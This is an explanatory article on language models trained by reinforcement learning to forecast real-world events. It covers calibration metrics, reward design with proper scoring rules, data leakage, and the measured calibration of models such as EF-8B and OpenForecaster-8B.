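# Language models trained to forecast: their calibration, their stated reasoning, and what probes of their activations show

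## What does it mean for a language model's forecast to be calibrated?

Judgemental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events, such as elections, appointments or court rulings, that cannot be predicted from a long series of past data alone. People make these forecasts on platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and decades of research, much of it by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, have shown that some people are reliably better at it than others. In recent years researchers have asked large language models the same kind of question and begun to train models specifically to forecast, usually by reinforcement learning on questions whose outcomes the trainers already know.

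A language model trained to forecast ends each response with a short answer and its estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right. Its forecasts are calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the forecasts given a probability of 0.7 come true. Calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful, and poorly calibrated forecasts can still contain a good deal of information, so researchers usually report several measures together.

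### One question from start to finish

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which language models turn news articles into forecasting questions. Its main product is OpenForesight, a public dataset of about 52,000 questions. One question from the pipeline asks whom Ukraine will confirm as its new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The background says that parliament is about to vote. The resolution criteria specify the source (parliament's official announcement), the date, and the form of the answer (a full name). The pipeline took the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, from a live blog in *The Guardian*. Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada (2025), announced that she had been appointed with 262 votes.

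The model receives the question and up to five passages that a search program picks from a news archive. To keep the passages from revealing the outcome, Chandak and colleagues restrict the search to articles that appeared at least a month before the resolution date, which is mid-June for the Ukraine question. According to Interfax's *Ukrainian parliament confirms Sviridenko as PM* (2025), President Zelensky had offered Sviridenko the post only several days before the vote. The question is therefore hard because no passage that the model could receive reported the offer.

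The prompt includes the scoring rule and instructions to think step by step, answer in a few words and attach a probability to the answer. The model writes a reasoning trace, the answer and the probability, in that order. One complete response is called a rollout. Because the software samples each word with some randomness, a second rollout on the same prompt can contain a different trace, answer and probability.

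Chandak and colleagues print an example from their model, OpenForecaster-8B, which was asked what name the new pope would take on 8 May 2025. The model wrote in its reasoning that the articles it was given covered Pope Francis's health and the conclave but no candidate's choice of name, and that popes tend to pick traditional names. It answered "Pius" with a probability of 0.1. The new pope became Leo XIV, so the forecast was wrong. But a calibrated model's answers at 0.1 should be wrong nine times in ten, so this one miss doesn't count against the model's calibration.

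Grading free-text answers takes judgement, since "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" must count as the same answer. Another language model does this grading. Chandak and colleagues found that two such graders agreed with each other on about 97% of responses, and that their own judgements matched the graders' in over 95% of cases. A few per cent of the outcomes used to calculate any calibration figure may therefore be mislabelled, which matters little for large gaps but more for small ones.

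### What the probability is a probability of

The Ukraine question could also have been asked in yes-or-no form, as "Will parliament confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July?" In this binary format, every forecaster gives a probability for the same event, and a forecast of 0.05 is as informative as one of 0.95. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses this format, with 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.

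In the open-ended format, the model chooses its own answer and gives the probability that this answer is right. Suppose one model names Svyrydenko at 0.3 and another names the sitting prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, also at 0.3. The first forecast counts as a hit and the second as a miss. A probability of 0.05 means that the model has no good candidate, rather than that something is unlikely to happen. Chandak and colleagues assign none of the remaining 0.95 to other answers, and concede in a footnote that this is technically wrong, because the model may well have a second guess.

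Calibration therefore measures different things in the two formats. On binary questions, it measures how well the model's probabilities fit events in the world. On open-ended questions, it measures how well those probabilities separate the model's good guesses from its bad ones, and a model can change its calibration by giving different answers. Most of the evidence on forecasting-tuned models and their activations comes from open-ended questions.

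### Three measures and ten forecasts

Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of forecast $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if not. Perfect calibration means that among all forecasts with $p = q$, the share with $y = 1$ is $q$, for every value of $q$. Real data never contain enough forecasts at each exact value, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them into bins, often ten of equal width:

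$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of the bin that came true and $\text{conf}(b)$ the bin's mean stated probability. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

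For both, lower is better. The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), captures discrimination, which is the ability to rank correct forecasts above incorrect ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect forecast at random and bet that the correct one has the higher probability; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect forecasts,

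$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs with } p_{\text{correct}} > p_{\text{incorrect}}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{n_1 n_0}$$

so that 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model makes five forecasts at 0.9, of which three come true, and five at 0.3, of which two come true. The fraction that came true is 0.6 in the upper bin, a gap of 0.3, and 0.4 in the lower bin, a gap of 0.1. Each bin has half the weight, so ECE is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. For the Brier score, the squared errors are 0.01 for each of the three hits at 0.9, 0.81 for each of the two misses at 0.9, 0.49 for each of the two hits at 0.3, and 0.09 for each of the three misses at 0.3. They total 2.90, or 0.29 per forecast. For AUROC, pairing each forecast that came true with each one that didn't gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The forecast that came true has the higher number in nine pairs and the lower number in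 four, and the other twelve are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

Suppose someone notices the pattern and replaces every forecast of 0.9 with 0.6 and every forecast of 0.3 with 0.4. The forecast in each bin now matches the observed frequency exactly, so ECE falls to 0. The Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.60 because the forecasts are still in the same order.

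| Ten forecasts, five of which come true | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three true), 0.3 for five (two true) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| The same after mapping 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 for the five that come true, 0.45 for the other five | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Rescaling a model's probabilities can repair its calibration but not its discrimination. As Sarfati and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so any rule that preserves the order does not change it. To rank forecasts better, a model needs information that its original probabilities did not contain. The forecaster in the last row of the table is very poorly calibrated but separates hits from misses perfectly. Reading its 0.55 as 1 and its 0.45 as 0 would make its forecasts flawless.

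The Brier score combines the two properties, but in an example this simple we can separate them. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (0.25 when half of them come true), minus a term for how far the groups' success rates spread around the average, plus a term for the squared calibration gaps. For the original ten forecasts, that is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.29. Recalibration removes the 0.05, but no rescaling can increase the 0.01, which is the full contribution of the forecaster's ability to tell one question from another.

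The example has two flaws. It fits and tests its rule on the same ten outcomes, whereas in practice one has to fit the rule on one set of resolved questions and test it on another. Ten forecasts are also too few to say much about calibration. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives five events a probability of 0.9 each, there is about an 8% chance that three or fewer will happen. ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten original forecasts go into one wide bin, the mean probability is 0.6 and the success rate is 0.5, so ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.10 only because overestimates at the top and underestimates at the bottom partly cancel.

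### Why a low calibration error proves little

The zero in the third row of the table can mislead, because a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of forecasts that come true, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will come true. For example, Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), which the company Eternis trained from the open model Qwen3-8B, gets about 37% of its test questions right in the experiments of Sarfati and colleagues. A copy that gave the same answers but assigned each a probability of 0.37 would have an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so its probabilities would be no help in deciding which forecasts to act on. Sarfati and colleagues note that any of their own classifiers that performs near chance gets a low ECE trivially, so they prefer the Brier score as a single summary.

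The Brier score can also favor the less accurate model on open-ended questions. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and always says 0.1, while another is right half the time and always says 0.5. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, and lower is better. The first model scores better because it gives answers that are very likely to be wrong and assigns them a low probability. It could not do this if both models had to assign probabilities to the same events. Brier scores can be safely compared when the answers are the same and only the confidence estimates differ, for instance when comparing a stated probability with another estimate for the same rollouts. When models give different answers, the comparison should also include their accuracy.

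Chandak and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the score. They give a correct answer $1-(p-1)^2$ and an incorrect one $-p^2$, so higher is better and the average equals accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score. The two imaginary models then get 0.01 and 0.25, with the better model scoring higher. Chandak and colleagues also use this score as part of the reward in training. They call it a Brier score too, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with ordinary Brier scores.

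### Uncertainty in the event and ignorance in the model

A probability of 0.3 can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty, for which Dai and colleagues use the standard terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the event itself, which no amount of study removes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the forecaster's lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced. Most research on the confidence of language models uses tasks such as mathematics, where all the uncertainty is epistemic and a perfect system would always be right with confidence 1. Even a perfect forecaster would have to give some events a probability such as 0.6, because their outcomes are partly random.

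The Ukraine question involves both kinds of uncertainty. Rzheutska and Nynko (2025), in *All change or small change?*, an article for Deutsche Welle, report that rumours of a government reshuffle had circulated for three years before it happened. In mid-June, no one may yet have decided who the successor would be, and to that extent better reading would not have helped. A few days before the vote, some people in Kyiv knew the name, and everyone else was uncertain only because they did not. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves as events unfold, but calibration does not distinguish between them. It requires only that a forecaster's probabilities accurately reflect the information available to them, so a poorly informed forecaster and a well-informed one can both be calibrated on the same questions.

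A single outcome also can't show which kind of uncertainty lay behind a forecast. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with two Beta distributions, each describing a belief about a probability. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. A forecaster with the first belief is fairly sure that the chance is close to 60%, while one with the second has only a vague idea. Both forecast 60%, so they receive the same score whether or not the event happens. To tell them apart, Dai and colleagues had to use a further signal, how much human forecasters agreed on the same question.

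Much of the uncertainty in open-ended questions looks like ignorance. Sarfati and colleagues sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer. EF-8B answered 86% to 94% of the questions correctly when the passages mentioned it, depending on the data split, and 26% to 33% when they did not. This comparison is not an experiment, and a question is probably easier if the press already mentions the correct answer a month ahead, but the gap is very large. It fits the kind of passages found in the prompts. For a question about which country in the Americas would report the most chikungunya cases by July 2025, the five passages that Chandak and colleagues print cover dengue, a vaccine and Latin America's economic outlook, and none gives chikungunya counts by country for 2025.

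### The number, the reasoning and the activations

A forecasting-tuned model asked about the Ukrainian vote gives a name, a probability and several paragraphs of reasoning. The probability is well calibrated if forecasts given that probability come true about that often. A second test is whether the probability tends to be higher for forecasts that come true than for those that don't. Researchers call the reasoning trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful trace might discuss three articles at length and never mention a fourth, the one whose removal would change the answer. A forecast can be well calibrated even if its trace is unfaithful.

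Researchers can study a language model's activations as well as the text it writes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers (36 in EF-8B). At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are its activations. Each vector depends on its own token and the ones before it, so the activations at the end of the prompt reflect the question and the passages before the model writes any reasoning. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record the activations and train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the forecast will prove correct. Sarfati and colleagues, who work at Eternis and at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to investigate both the stated probabilities and the reasoning traces of forecasting-tuned models.

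## How does forecasting training shape the probabilities a model states?

A model generates its stated probability as text, so training can change it just as it changes an answer or a line of reasoning. In reinforcement learning on resolved questions, a formula turns each forecast and its outcome into a reward, and an algorithm makes better-rewarded responses more likely. The choice of formula strongly affects calibration because some rewards are highest on average when the model states its real chance of being right, while others don't depend on the stated number.

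### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. Suppose the model samples four rollouts on the yes-or-no version of the Ukraine question, with final probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 that Svyrydenko would be confirmed. Parliament confirmed her, so if the reward is minus the squared error, the rewards are −0.81, −0.64, −0.49 and −0.16. GRPO subtracts the group's average, −0.525, from each reward to get "advantages" of −0.285, −0.115, 0.035 and 0.365. It then adjusts the model's weights so that every token in the rollouts at 0.3 and 0.6 becomes slightly more likely on this prompt, and every token in the other two slightly less likely. A limit on update size and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small.

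Nobody grades the reasoning in this procedure, so a rollout that reached 0.6 through a bad argument is reinforced or discouraged as much as one that reached it through a good argument. A single outcome is also a noisy signal. If the chance in mid-June was 10%, then 0.1 was the best of the four forecasts, but the update moved the model away from it. Such errors cancel out only over many questions. Chandak and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions especially noisy because even incorrect reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time, which is one reason they train mainly on open-ended questions.

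### Past events as the model's future

Trainers can get feedback on a model's forecasts without waiting weeks or months for each event to happen. They ask about events that occurred after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. That text doesn't include the outcomes, which the trainers can already look up.

The method fails if the outcome reaches the model some other way. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parametric leakage, where the model's original training text already contained the outcome, from feature leakage, where the prompt contains information from after the forecast date.

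Parametric leakage is hard to rule out because developers don't always publish a training cutoff. Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff for the Qwen3 models, and the models gave inconsistent answers when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore treated the April 2025 release of the weights as the latest possible cutoff and tested only on events from May to August 2025. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also started from a Qwen3 model. They state that all their training events fall after the model's cutoff, but their test forecasts begin in February 2025, two months before the release, so their test events are less certain to fall after the cutoff than Chandak and colleagues' are.

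Automatically generated questions often contain their own answers, a problem called feature leakage. In the pipeline of Chandak and colleagues, over 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks still had this problem. A language model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a plain text search caught the rest. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 questions without this cleaning, it became worse at forecasting. They suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as copying the answer from the prompt, that don't work on clean questions.

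The choice of questions can also leak information. A question such as "Will X happen before the end of the year?" can resolve early only if X happens, so a collection of questions that have resolved so far contains too many that ended in "yes". In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) addressed this by limiting their test set to questions originally due to close before they assembled it. They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their data and saw no notable difference between date order and random order. The two projects used different models, question formats and rewards, so it isn't clear why repetition did harm in only one.

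### Why truthful reporting earns the most

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward was

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

which is the ordinary Brier score with its sign reversed. Suppose that, given the information in the prompt, the event has a chance $q$ of happening. The model then receives $-(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $-p^2$ with probability $1-q$, so the expected reward is

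$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the squared term is zero only when $p=q$. Truthful reporting therefore earns a higher average reward than stating any other number. Formulas with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. A model that states 0.9 for events with a chance of 0.7 earns 0.04 less per question on average than one that states 0.7.

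*Future-as-Label* uses another strictly proper rule, the log score:

$$R = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The log reward's expected value is also greatest when the stated probability $p$ equals the true probability $q$, since the derivative, $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only there. The log reward penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier reward does. If a model states 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier reward is −0.98 and the log reward is −4.6. At 0.999 the Brier reward barely changes, but the log reward falls to −6.9, and at exactly 1 it would be minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

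The training data consist of 5,120 generated questions about politics, economics and companies. The forecaster, Qwen3-32B, receives only news from before the forecast date and samples four rollouts per question. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, determines the outcome from later news without seeing the forecasts. Its errors will add some noise to the reward, but they don't depend on the forecasts, so the forecaster can't earn reward by writing persuasively. On Metaculus questions, this training roughly halved the calibration error.

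A proper scoring rule guarantees that the best possible policy is truthful, but training may not reach that policy. The algorithm may distort the reward before applying it, and each update changes the reasoning and the answer as well as the stated probability.

### A reward for correctness alone

Most reinforcement learning for mathematics and code gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model states a probability of 0.2 or 0.99, so nothing in the reward keeps stated probabilities in line with the success rate.

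Training that rewards only correctness tends to raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already heavily overconfident before this training, and became somewhat more so.

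Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the reward itself causes this. They show that a model can maximize expected correctness by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and they claim that every optimal model must do so. That claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same expected reward. The proof also concerns the probability that the model produces a response, which can differ from the confidence it states.

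A weaker version of the argument holds for forecasting. Suppose Svyrydenko has a 30% chance of becoming prime minister and every other candidate has less. A model that maximizes accuracy names her in every rollout, because naming anyone else would lower its expected score. Measuring confidence by how often the rollouts agree would then give 100% for an answer that has a 30% chance of being right. If the model's stated probability follows that agreement, it will also be far too high.

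Chandak and colleagues trained a model to make open-ended forecasts, rewarding it only for correct answers. On their validation questions, the model scored below zero on their version of the Brier score. It would have scored higher, at exactly zero, if it had assigned a probability of 0 to every answer.

### Rewarding the answer and the number together

When questions are open-ended, the reward has to improve both the model's answer and the probability $p$ it states for that answer. Chandak and colleagues score a correct answer $1-(1-p)^2$ and an incorrect one $-p^2$. This score is 1 minus the Brier score for questions with many possible outcomes, which adds up the squared errors over all of them. The total error is $(1-p)^2$ for a correct answer and $p^2 + 1$ for an incorrect one, where the extra 1 comes from giving the true answer a probability of 0.

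If the chosen answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected score is

$$q\bigl(1-(1-p)^2\bigr)-(1-q)p^2 = 2pq-p^2 = q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The expected score is greatest at $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$, so truthful reporting is again optimal and a better answer scores higher. But because $q$ is squared, the expected score is tiny for difficult questions. Improving an answer's chance of being correct from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525, while giving an answer with a 5% chance instead of no answer adds only 0.0025.

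Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with this score alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Noise in training might explain this. The score's optimum alone doesn't, because a 5% guess still earns slightly more on average than "Unknown", which earns 0. The guess earns −0.0025 the nineteen times out of twenty it is wrong and 0.0975 the one time it is right. Training therefore gives the model many small pushes away from guessing and a rare larger push toward it, which average out to a very small push toward guessing.

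To fix this, they added 1 to the reward for a correct answer. The extra term doesn't depend on $p$, so stating $q$ still maximizes the expected reward, and that maximum is now $q+q^2$.

| Chance that the answer is right | Score alone ($q^2$) | Score plus accuracy ($q+q^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("Unknown") | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.19 |

With the combined reward, a 5% guess is worth 21 times as much as with the score alone, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Accuracy on the validation set was also higher, and the score was equally good.

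Damani and colleagues proposed a closely related method in 2025, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), for mathematics and factual questions. Its reward is $c-(p-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p$ is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct. The reward is therefore $1-(1-p)^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for an incorrect one, which Chandak and colleagues note is the same as their score. The reward they call "only Brier score" therefore already counts correctness once, and their preferred reward counts it twice.

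Suppose the reward is $w$ for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated probability. A model that has probability $q$ of being correct, and truthfully states it, has an expected reward of $wq-q(1-q)=q^2+(w-1)q$. If $w$ is below 1, this is negative for any $q$ between 0 and $1-w$, so on a hard question the model would get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a probability of 0. For a guess with a 5% chance of being correct, this happens whenever $w$ is below 0.95. RLCR's weight of 1 is the lowest at which every increase in $q$ raises the expected reward, though on the hardest questions the gain is close to zero.

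RLCR also changes the response format. According to *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), the model writes its solution and answer first, then a separate passage of reasoning about its uncertainty, and finally the confidence score. Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on competition mathematics and found that it produced much better calibration but noticeably lower accuracy than correctness-only GRPO. They were comparing it with their own method, and mathematics lacks the randomness of real events, so it is unclear how large this trade-off is in forecasting.

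### The OpenForecaster recipe

To train OpenForecaster-8B, Chandak and colleagues collected about 248,000 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times*. DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions per article, about 745,000 in total. Llama-4-Maverick rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly establish the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article. The researchers also removed leaked answers, questions with numerical answers, and questions that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183 questions. As a check, they gave Qwen3-32B the source articles, and it could answer 95% of the questions.

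They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in its reasoning mode. Each prompt contained zero to five news passages, with the number chosen at random so that the model would learn to handle varying amounts of evidence. The model sampled eight responses per question. The reward for each was the score plus accuracy, with a penalty of 1 if the program couldn't extract an answer or a probability. Qwen3-4B judged correctness during training and Llama-4-Scout did so in the final tests, so exploiting the first judge's weaknesses would be less likely to raise the test results.

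The training set also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the ordinary Brier reward. An experiment with 20,000 questions per run shows why. Training on open-ended questions alone raised the validation score on open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions alone raised it only to 0.004. But open-ended training did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A half-and-half mixture reached 0.065 on the open-ended questions and improved the yes-or-no forecasts as well. Skill at stating probabilities in one format evidently doesn't transfer fully to the other.

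### How normalization pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1

After subtracting the group's average reward, the original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that easy and hard problems produce updates of similar size. When a model is trained to state probabilities, this division can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule.

For example, an event might have a 90% chance of happening, with three rollouts stating 0.9 and a fourth stating 1. If the event happens, the fourth rollout gets a reward of 0 and the others get −0.01. If it doesn't, the fourth gets −1 and the others get −0.81. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the fourth rollout an advantage of 0.0075 if the event happens and −0.1425 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is −0.0075, so training correctly discourages the overconfident forecast.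 Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the two advantages to 1.73 and −1.73. Their weighted average is about 1.39, so training now encourages the overconfident forecast.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out the general effect, extending a result by Bereket and Leskovec for yes-or-no events. For large groups, training with the division pulls the stated probabilities toward a distorted target,

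$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the true chance of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is how much the rewards vary between rollouts when $k$ happens. (A small constant added to $\sigma_k$ is left out here.) If the rollouts cluster around 0.9, their Brier rewards vary about nine times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. The odds in the target therefore rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 0.99. As the forecasts move up, the target moves further up as well. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues note, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

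Turtel and colleagues observed this drift in their Polymarket model. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since some events are close to certain, but the examples are hard to defend. The model gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. In another trace, it wrote "unless I'm missing something" and then stated a probability of 1.

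Removing the division also made some responses switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. With these penalties and a training set enlarged by 100,000 generated questions, 13.1% of the forecasts fell in the extreme ranges. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It produced the most accurate of the models trained on the 10,000 original questions.

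Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the same model with and without the division, once with the Brier reward and once with the log reward. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse, mostly by harming calibration, but had little effect on how often the model's top choice was right. Chandak and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* also leave the division out, so omitting it has become common practice in this field.

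### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

GRPO normally gives one reward to the whole response, so the penalty for a badly chosen stated probability also applies to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict in overconfident models. If correct responses also tend to be more confident, making them more likely raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that under these conditions the updates for accuracy and for calibration partly oppose each other.

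Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* gives the calibration reward as minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the correctness of the individual response with the share of correct responses in the group.

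The reward must compare stated confidence with the share of correct responses in the group, because absolute distance from a single outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 1 is off by 0.3 on average, while a stated confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.42, so a reward based on single outcomes would encourage overconfidence. When the reward uses the group's share and 70% of the responses are correct, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores best.

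On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. Ma and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and the method may work less well in forecasting. Rollouts on a mathematics problem succeed or fail separately, so their average shows how reliable the model is on that problem, whereas rollouts on a forecasting question all depend on one event. If all eight name Svyrydenko, the group's success rate is either 0 or 1, and averaging does not reduce the uncertainty about what parliament will do. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* also notes that DCPO separates the two rewards incompletely, because both still change the same weights. Sarfati and colleagues later used a model trained with DCPO as a demanding test for their probes.

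### Agents that search, and questions without known answers

In the recipes above, a program collects the evidence before the model sees the question. AlphaBet, a system by Ye and colleagues, also trains the model to find evidence. The model can search a news archive, open articles and run Python code. It forecasts the same event on several dates, each time with access only to news published by then. Each forecast receives its own Brier reward, so 1,028 Polymarket events yield 3,965 training tasks. All the events came after the July 2025 release of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air.

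On events from March to May 2026, training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score covers all answer options and runs from 0 to 2.) A model trained on only one date per event reached 0.668. To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to several models. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Giving the same model the trained agent's articles instead of the untrained agent's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from better use of the evidence. The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 when neither model had any articles, so part of the gain did not depend on evidence.

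They also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method. In their setup, where the model does its own searching, this training raised its accuracy slightly but worsened its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.765. The model also searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast compared with 12.4 before the training, perhaps because it had learned to forecast from passages that someone else had selected.

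*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the risk of leaked outcomes by training models on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, the system selects 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve by the next day. The model searches the web and states a probability for each, and the system stores the complete rollouts. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model, again using minus the squared error as the reward. Over eight days, three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

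The live loop discarded about 36% of its questions because their outcomes could not be retrieved at the scheduled time. The remaining questions all resolve within a day, so the training provides little evidence about forecasts months ahead. The agents could also visit prediction markets, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy the crowd's probability.

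### What is known about the training of EF-8B

Sarfati and colleagues ran most of their probe experiments on EF-8B, but they describe its training only briefly. They report that Eternis trained the model on OpenForesight's training questions in the style of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training on outcomes that a program can check. They note that RLVR most often rewards correctness alone. But an RLVR reward can also include a Brier term, as OpenForecaster-8B's does, so it's unclear from their description which kind EF-8B received. They also built a version of the dataset with about half as much retrieved text per question, which they haven't released.

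The missing detail affects how to interpret the model's calibration. Overconfidence would be unsurprising if the model was trained on correctness alone, but would suggest a problem in the optimization if it was trained with a proper scoring rule. EF-8B and OpenForecaster-8B share a base model and a set of training questions, so differences between them largely reflect the rest of their training, including the reward.

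## Are forecasting-tuned models well calibrated, and how much does recalibration fix?

Forecasting training usually brings a model's stated probabilities closer to its success rate, but the trained models still tend to be overconfident, and the size of the error depends heavily on the questions. The table below gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and success rate, for three forecasting-tuned models. The figures for EF-8B come from Sarfati and colleagues. Dai and colleagues tested the other two models on questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi, an American prediction market. Turtel and colleagues, who developed Future-as-Label-32B, also tested it on two question sets of their own.

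| Model | Test questions | ECE of base model | ECE after forecasting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 302 open-ended, ten rollouts each | – | 0.093 |
| EF-8B | 296 of the same, with shorter prompts | – | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| EF-8B | Sky Sports | – | 0.089 |
| EF-8B | Al Jazeera | – | 0.178 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 1,614 from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.164 | 0.084 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 3,208 from Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.093 |
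| Future-as-Label-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Future-as-Label-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Future-as-Label-32B | 1,614 from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.046 |
| Future-as-Label-32B | 3,208 from Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.159 |

The EF-8B rows have no entry for the base model, so they show how well calibrated EF-8B is but not how much its training helped. Training lowered the error in five of the other six rows, often by half or more, and raised it in one.

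### Where EF-8B is overconfident

Sarfati and colleagues found that, on the 302 test questions, EF-8B was nearly calibrated for forecasts below 0.5 but systematically overconfident for those above. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44% of the time. Someone who acted on every forecast above 0.5 would therefore act on many that were more likely to be wrong than right.

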